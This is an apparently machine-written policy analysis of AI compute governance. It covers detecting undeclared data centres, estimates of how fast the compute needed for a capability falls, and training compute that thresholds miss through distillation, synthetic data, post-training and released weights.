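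Estimates of smuggling offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines one method based on chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains with another based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells. The first method assumes that between 10% and 80% of the smuggling has come to light.

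The often-quoted figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips may involve the same confusion of units. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, reproduced by Epoch AI, was 452,000 H100-equivalents, or about 378,000 physical chips.

The smuggling estimate is of the same order of magnitude as Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million, but the two measure different things. Smuggled chips may be in a publicly known data centre, and an undeclared one may contain legally bought chips.

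The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about tracing chips. Its scenario for an agreement between the United States and China assumes that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through customer records. A reader's comment on the group's *Plan A* (2026) quotes the underlying estimate, which assumes that both countries act competently. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

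For the stock at the end of 2025, that range amounts to 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The lower figure would fill two sites of about the smallest size that satellites reliably find, or 20 much smaller ones. A regulator who could trace all but 0.1% of the world's compute would therefore still need a way to detect small sites.

### Comparing purchases with installed chips

Sales records are most useful when someone compares them with an inspection. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are a reason to investigate but don't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

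A comparison like this works whether the missing chips are in one building or fifty, so it usefully complements satellite images. It requires that someone recorded the purchase and counted the installed chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this information to become scarcer as sites shrink, because a small site has fewer employees and a lower public profile. A registry would help by requiring a record for every chip, including those in small purchases that no journalist or analyst would notice.

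### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A large project requires many people, and any of them might talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give such people a central place in a scheme with six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
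- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

They think a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, so the scheme would still work if one layer failed. They treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

The layers offer less redundancy against undeclared sites than against false declarations. A sensor on a known server can reveal that its owner lied about a training run, but it can't observe a server in a building that nobody knows about. The first three layers help find such a building only indirectly, for instance when combined with a complete account of where every chip went. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can reveal it directly. Baker and colleagues consider these three the readiest to use because they need little new technology, but describe their effectiveness as unclear.

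The number of people involved is part of the reason. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report within a year is then 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. Anyone who knows enough to be suspicious counts, including the people who deliver the chips, wire the building and pay the bills, as well as the engineers.

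The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that people decide independently whether to talk. A state can choose loyal staff and threaten their families, and then 200 people may be no more likely to talk than 20. Baker and colleagues therefore say that a whistleblower programme depends on both the number and the loyalty of the people involved, and they discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own government. Interviews have a similar weakness because they work only if people can't lie convincingly.

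Intelligence agencies can search without the other country's permission, but they may be unable to share what they find without exposing a source. A treaty partner might then have to accept an accusation without seeing the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. These must be close to the suspected site, so they are useful for confirming a lead, especially about an underground facility, but not for searching a whole country.

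Nobody outside governments knows how well the agencies do this work. They may be able to find sites much smaller than 10 MW, or they may not have tried. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only hope that the United States has a credible secret estimate of China's compute. Public research is therefore a poor guide to the smallest site a well-resourced state could find.

### How much an unsuccessful search proves

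Deliberate concealment is the other large uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Neither they nor anyone else who publishes on the subject has a measured detection rate for owners who are trying to hide, so a regulator has to assume one to interpret a search that finds nothing.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has an undeclared 100 MW site. If a search would find such a site 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. A search might find a 1 MW site only 10% of the time, in which case finding nothing would lower the same 10% chance only to about 9%. Both detection rates are illustrations.

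A verifier should therefore report the smallest site its search could have found along with the result. Evidence might support the claim that there are no undeclared sites above 10 MW, at least where owners are not hiding them, but it can't support the claim that there are none of any size. Reporting the size limit also shows the scheme's designer which clusters are too small to find by searching for buildings and have to be addressed by tracing chips.

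## Estimating how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Satellite searches miss small data centres, and this matters more the less compute a dangerous capability takes. Estimates of how fast the compute needed falls range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers measure different things.

### What software progress measures

When capability is plotted against training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the line slopes upwards for any given set of methods. A better algorithm or better training data shifts the line to the left, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Software progress is how far the line shifts in a year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP last year takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP now.

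The shift also helps a developer who keeps using the same amount of compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP now produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods. Researchers call the larger number the run's effective compute.

Software progress lowers the number of FLOP a capability takes, and it is easily confused with other trends. Faster and cheaper chips lower the price of a FLOP but not the number needed. Finished models also get cheaper to run, and according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), better algorithms cut that cost about threefold a year. This matches the best-known estimate for training, but it covers only the cost of running a model.

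### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes two kinds of software progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better software brings to the most capable models. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute, and nobody has made that comparison.

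Anyone setting a fixed compute threshold needs to know the catch-up rate, because the threshold fails once a developer can reproduce a known dangerous capability with less compute than the threshold. Frontier progress matters more for predicting when a new capability will first appear.

Software's contribution at the frontier can differ greatly from its effect on the compute needed for a fixed capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They found that compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, so better software contributed fairly little there. Yet the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among the major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small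 developers were included. If these falls took about two years, they amount to roughly 7-fold and 90-fold a year.

Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the capability is possible, may be able to read how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the earlier model's outputs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 over the period, or about 3 a year. The rest of the saving came from techniques that particular companies or models used.

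### Estimates from released models

The best-known estimate, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, which people usually round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for its range of a 2- to 6-fold fall per year.

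The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Mertens and colleagues' data also contradict the assumption. Even after adjusting for company and release date, they found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

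Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 with a simpler method, measuring capability by score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of target scores, Scher found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute. The median across target scores was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted toward the target scores Scher trusted most was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

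The results for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, which a commenter on the post took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also attributed the high average to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient software with enormous amounts of compute. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16 times a year and the average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but still thought the fall in the average was large, since it probably came from Grok-3 alone.

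Grok-3 shows how the method can mislead. It was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but software did not become ten times better in that week. The method also selects the models with the lowest compute estimates, so an estimate that is too low can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a fall in required compute of about 200 times a year because the source database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

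The commenter's other objections are harder to test. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for popular benchmarks or to have seen the test questions in their training data, and both make scores overstate what a model can do. Newer models also do more of their "reasoning" when they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher accepts the first two as important limitations but thinks the compute needed for use matters little for catastrophic risk, citing a study in which AI-written software exploits cost about $24 each.

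Scher's own forecast, which takes other studies into account, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The commenter, accepting Scher's data, predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall of almost 13 times. The two disagreed far more about the method than about the likely outcome, and the commenter agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

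Old and new models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To estimate software progress, they first measured how much capability rises with compute within one family of models, where the software hardly changes, and attributed any further improvement to software. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50. The first step is the weak point because it relied on only 12 of Meta's Llama models. A check that resembled Scher's method gave a central estimate of 10, with a range of 2 to 400.

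Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which are trained to imitate a stronger model. Scher objects that existing models will normally help to train later ones. Including distilled models, as Scher does, seems better for setting a threshold, because a developer trying to catch up will use whatever help is available.

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho compared the published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a capability falls, and found that their error ranges ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training), is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day. It is a judgement based on several weak studies, but it is probably the best central figure available.

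### Why controlled experiments give lower rates

Researchers who retrain small models under controlled conditions find much slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public training recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10^19 FLOP. Together, newer recipes and data reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

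A public competition gives a similar estimate. Entrants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from their records that, with the data held constant, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. A rough allowance for better data raises this to about 2.2. Some of the entrants' tricks may work only at that model size.

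In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) is sceptical of the fast estimates, while disclaiming any expertise in training language models. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the switch to the Transformer, add up to less than tenfold. Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the original training cost, and tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to engineering that saves time and money but not FLOP, 5 to better algorithms and 8 to better data. Together, the last two would cut the compute needed by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 a year.

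These lower figures don't refute Scher's, because the experiments leave out much of what changed after 2023, including post-training and distillation, and use far less compute than any model a regulator would worry about. But the figures are a reason to doubt that the recent rate will last. Part of that rate may come from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this change was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If that was a single gain within a two-year period, removing it would lower a rate of 16 times a year to about 5, and a rate of 60 to about 19.

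### Better data and distillation

If software improved tenfold a year, it would have improved about a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this puzzling, because the two models' algorithms are not very different. Better training data is probably part of the explanation. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that it accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully selected text, and they now spend billions of dollars on data from human experts and other sources.

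Patel and Han support this view. In their experiments, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 by 2025, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, though the combined gain is smaller than the product of the two. Gundlach is less convinced, and suspects that developers gained as much from using more text and repeating it less often as from choosing better text. Gundlach estimates that better quality alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 over a similar period.

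Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capability with about 3% of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so the apparent saving reflects this omission as much as better software.

### Gains that grow with scale

Another part of the explanation is that some innovations save more compute in larger runs. On the graph, they make the line steeper as well as shifting it left. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, which almost all current language models use, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced after 2017.

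In an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which Ho's review describes, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied this factor by about 2.6. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gave a factor of more than 20,000. Gundlach and colleagues now report factors of 7.9 and 29 at two levels of accuracy within the experiments. Adding other innovations, they extrapolate a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023 for runs of about 10^22 FLOP, an average of 2.1 times a year from 2012.

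The Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data account for 88% of that total, measured on a logarithmic scale. The many smaller improvements that the team tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating the trend over another five orders of magnitude. The team also did not test better data or anything invented after 2023. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly strong, but the evidence for how big that advantage is in a large run is weak.

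Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the most compute have gained the most from new algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP, they think a decade of algorithmic progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the gain from better hardware. But a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which a regulator would consider small, is large enough to benefit fully from the Transformer. It can perform 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, roughly a thousand times the compute at which they calculated a 3,360-fold gain.

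Scale-dependence matters more for what happens after governments limit compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that some past progress came from using the same algorithms in ever larger runs. The early version of the team's figures implies a total gain of 155 times, instead of 21,400 times, if compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. This roughly halves the yearly rate on a logarithmic scale. A cap on the size of training runs might therefore stay effective for longer than past rates suggest.

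That argument assumes that nobody finds another innovation like the Transformer. If somebody does, scale-dependence makes the threshold fail sooner, because the reduction in compute is greatest for capabilities that used to need the most. A new method that cut compute 3-fold for a run of 10^24 FLOP and 10-fold for a run of 10^26 FLOP would bring the larger run's capability down to 10^25 FLOP. Improvements in data may instead help small models most. Patel and Han suspect this is true of careful filtering, since large models have room to learn from text of mixed quality.

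### When AI systems do the research

All the estimates above describe periods when people did most of the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models can now choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model attempted eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model designed the experiments, a separate AI agent coded and ran them on a single H100, and the model used the results to plan the next round, with up to 40 hours of H100 time per task. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

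The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the experimental compute to reach a comparable result. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled about every 14.6 months both before and since then.

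Research also depends on choosing the right problems and testing ideas at scale, so a 2.3-fold gain in experimental efficiency doesn't mean that software progress is 2.3 times faster. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the tasks to be easy to check and to give quick feedback, unlike much real research. To show what could happen if the trend continues and applies to real research, they put it into a model from the AI Futures Project. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, although they call the substitution naive.

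Ho expects a shortage of compute to slow automated research, but would still give roughly a 15% chance that software improves by a factor of 100,000 in one year once AI has taken over the research. In that case, a capability that had required 10^26 FLOP would require 10^21, which one H100 could perform in about a month.

A regulator would want early warning of such a change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies report each year how much less compute they need to reach a given score. This would avoid much of the guesswork in the public estimates, which depend on outsiders' figures for training compute. But it could be expensive, because a company might have to train extra models that it has no other use for.

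### Research under a compute limit

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a limit on compute might also slow software progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing them could require many chips at once.

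Even strict limits, such as capping experiments at the compute used to train GPT-2 or researchers at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. But among experiments that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be 10^24 FLOP, and a strict cap would affect more of the research.

Barnett counts each innovation once, however much compute it saved, so the very few innovations to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past gains get no more weight than the others. The count also leaves out failed experiments and the later work of confirming that an idea works in large models. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but not at large scale. A compute cap might therefore allow researchers to invent the next Transformer but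 make it hard for them to recognise its value. They might overcome this by learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones, one of several possibilities in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A cap would probably slow software progress, but nobody has good evidence of how much.

### What happens to a 10^26 FLOP requirement

The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is what 8,000 H100s perform in a year at 40% utilisation. If software progress divides the compute needed by *r* each year, the capability takes 10^26/*r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

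| Software progress per year | Time for the requirement to halve | FLOP after 1 year | FLOP after 2 years | FLOP after 3 years | H100s for a year-long run after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 300 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 8 |
| 20 times | 2.8 months | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^22 | 1 |

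After three years, the requirement in the top row is a thousand times the one in the bottom row, while uncertainty about utilisation changes the number of chips by a factor of about three. Someone would still need a small data centre if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, but one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers would be enough if it falls by a factor of 10.

The bottom two rows are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. They assume a recent rate will continue for three more years, but Scher's data cover only about two and a half years, and much less for the highest scores. Most of the models in those data took far less than 10^26 FLOP, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for a capability that took that much can fall to what a single server can provide.

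An estimate that the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year looks too low for planning. The main estimates from recent models lie between 6 and 60 times a year, and the experiments that found less than 3 left out methods that a developer trying to catch up would use. Planners could reasonably use 10 times a year as the central case, 3 as the favourable case, and 20 to test whether the scheme would still work if the compute needed fell faster than expected.

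A faster decline also shortens the best length for a training run by a group with a fixed stock of chips, from about 11 months if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year to about five months if it falls by a factor of 10. The group would need about twice as many chips to perform the same number of FLOP in five months as in 11.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Halting research could stop the compute requirement from falling further but could not raise it again, because developers would already have the better methods.

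## Capability gained from compute the threshold does not count

Later developers need less compute partly because they can build on models that others have already used compute to train. They can train a new model on a stronger model's answers, or start from its trained parameters instead of random ones. The chips may then report the new run's FLOP correctly, but that total is a poor measure of what the new model can do.

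Uncounted compute mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then took 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers now put much more compute into other stages, and the law counts only some of them.

### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The result depends on the compute used to train the teacher, to run it to produce outputs, and to train the student on those outputs. Training the teacher usually takes the most compute, and it may have happened years earlier at another company. Some researchers use "distillation" only when the student copies the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The US government also uses it for training on the teacher's text.

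The European Commission leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. A March 2026 amendment removed that provision and adopted California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

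The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, doesn't mention distillation in its definition of a frontier model either. It would let the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

A teacher model can use far more training compute than its student, as with Meta's Llama 4 models from 2025. Meta trained the mid-sized Maverick with help from a much larger model, Behemoth. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which at six FLOP per parameter per token comes to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Behemoth's 288 billion parameters and roughly 30 trillion tokens give about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 23 times as much. Maverick is therefore well below the European threshold, even though its teacher is well above it.

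Those totals don't show how much of Maverick's ability came from Behemoth. DistilBERT, which nearly matched its teacher with about 3% of the compute, is still clearer evidence of what a student model can gain.

### How much distillation explains

In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

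The amount of text doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. If a company collected 10 billion tokens, they would be a tiny part of a model's training data, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 1,500 times as many. But developers use far less data in post-training and choose it much more carefully, so 10 billion tokens could matter a great deal there. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs, and nobody has published such a comparison for these companies.

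The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1's release in January 2025. They can't have contributed to the original R1, though they might have contributed to later versions of either model.

More important for compute accounting, the extraction itself takes little compute. A model performs about two operations per parameter to produce a token. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, producing 10 billion tokens takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the European threshold. A rule that counted those operations would therefore barely change the student's total.

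The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of that data would cost $150,000. The figure also omits the much larger amount that American companies spent training the teacher models.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced, such as textbook passages or worked solutions. A developer typically generates more than it needs, filters out the poor examples and trains on the rest. Generating the data uses FLOP before the training run begins, possibly on other chips, and a meter would record them as ordinary use of a finished model.

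The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating publicly available synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention generating data. California's count also combines initial training with later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

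Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, which it calls a relatively extreme case. A model with the same ratio and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would total about 1.1 × 10^25 under the European count, just over the threshold. Without data generation, the total would be 9 × 10^24. The difference is smaller than the 30% error the Commission allows in developers' estimates.

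Neither way of counting includes the training of GPT-4o, the stronger model that produced phi-4's data. Other kinds of help from models are harder to classify. Kimi K2's developers used models to generate whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. The compute used to generate an environment affects what a model learns even if the environment never appears in its training text.

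### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both train an existing model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts and adjusting the parameters both use compute.

For example, 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, from about 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The result comes from one competition, in a subject where a program can easily check answers, so other abilities may improve less.

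Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute, partly because post-training used so little. It usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They also acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

That argument no longer holds up well. In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast can't continue once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's compute, but by then it uses too much compute to ignore.

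European and American rules count reinforcement learning when the original developer does it, though the Commission leaves out the compute for training the separate reward models that score attempts. If another company modifies the model, the Commission asks whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that downloaded DeepSeek's base model and repeated the R1-Zero training would have used a fifth, so the test would miss it despite the 61-point gain.

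The Commission uses a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few modifications to exceed the limit for now and says it may revise its approach. New York's definition of a frontier developer appears to depend on the compute the developer itself has used, so it too would probably exclude most companies that adapt someone else's model.

### Released weights

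When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone who downloads them can skip the part of training that uses the most compute. The relevant threshold is then the compute needed for the later training alone.

Suppose a capability requires pre-training with 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning with a fifth as much. A group training from scratch needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 960 H100-years. A group that starts from published pre-trained weights needs only the reinforcement learning, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 160 H100-years. If the reinforcement learning takes only 1% as much compute as pre-training, the group needs eight H100-years, which one standard Nvidia server can supply in a year. A threshold set for complete training runs would be far too high to catch either case.

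Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the most dangerous modifications, which remove a model's safeguards, take negligible compute. No practical FLOP limit would detect them. But teaching a model something it can't yet do may still take a substantial training run, whereas removing a refusal makes an existing ability available.

Under the AI Act, a company that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk keeps all its obligations for that model, including for its own later changes. Those obligations don't cover changes made by unrelated companies. By 2025, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of others.

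### Computation when the model answers

A model can also perform better by using more compute when it answers. It may reason at greater length, make several attempts and choose the best, or use tools such as a web browser. This compute is used after training, each time somebody runs the model. The American definitions count only training compute, and the AI Act's recital on cumulative compute covers only methods used "prior to deployment".

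Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model from late 2024 that was probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest questions in a mathematics test. But o1-high had both extra training and more time to answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's o3, from 2025, did significantly better with tools than without them, with the same training.

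Counting this compute towards a threshold would also be misleading, because a yearly total would depend mostly on how many people use a model rather than on the compute spent on each problem, which affects how well the model solves it. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10^16 FLOP, or about 25 seconds on an H100 at 40% utilisation. A billion such answers would add up to 10^25 FLOP.

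Published weights make this compute harder to observe, because a cloud company no longer has to run the model. Gomes notes that people can already run compressed versions of many models on consumer hardware.

### Accounting fixes and what a chip can attest

An equipped chip can count operations more easily than it can determine what they contributed to a model. The table shows what a completed flexHEG might attest if a ledger travels with the data between equipped chips.

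| What a regulator wants to know | What the chips could attest |
|---|---|
| Operations performed in a run | The total, once reliable meters exist |
| Compute behind the starting weights | The total if equipped chips did the training; otherwise only which file the developer loaded |
| Compute behind synthetic data | The total if equipped chips generated the data and the ledger stayed attached |
| Which model wrote a purchased or downloaded text | Only that the text came from outside |
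| What the finished model can do | Only which weights ran a particular test |

The most direct fix is to count all the compute that contributed to a model. The Commission generally does this but exempts the compute used to train teacher models. Without that exemption, the total for every student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would be at least 10^26 FLOP, even for a tiny model that learned one narrow skill. New York's original rule avoided this by setting a $5 million minimum for the student's cost. That was crude but more workable than counting all the compute, since a regulator needed to know only which model was the teacher and how much the student had cost.

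Chips could support a full count if the teacher and student models both ran on equipped hardware and the ledger stayed attached to everything passed between them. When a developer buys answers from another company's service, they arrive as plain text, which can't be reliably traced to its author. The best evidence would then be the teacher company's usage records. The NSA, CISA and FBI already urge American companies to look for anomalous accounts and share what they find.

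Some treaty drafts include a separate limit on post-training. The count starts when a developer loads existing weights, so there is no need to reconstruct the model's whole history. A chip could sign a digital fingerprint of the weights file along with the number of operations performed afterwards.

It is difficult to tell which of those operations are training. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against owners who try to mislead them, and telling training from other work is easier than telling fine-tuning from pre-training. Reinforcement learning is even harder to identify, because much of it consists of the model writing answers, as it would for a customer. A regulator would need signed records of the software as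 well as operation counts. Even then, the limit would not cover a student model that started from random parameters and learned from a teacher model's text, because its whole run would count as pre-training.

Testing a model's capabilities directly works however the model acquired them. The AI Act already allows this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

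If testers allow a model 500 tokens of reasoning and a user can allow it 50,000, the test result may greatly understate what that user can achieve. Testers should report the compute and tools they allowed along with the score. Chips could help by confirming that the developer later used the same weights it submitted for testing, but they can't show that the test measured everything the model can do.

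Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold to choose which models to test. This is sensible for models trained from scratch, but a capable student model with a small compute total may never be tested. The Commission's power to designate smaller models can fill this gap only if somebody notices the model, which is likely if a company sells it to the public but much less likely if the developer keeps it private.

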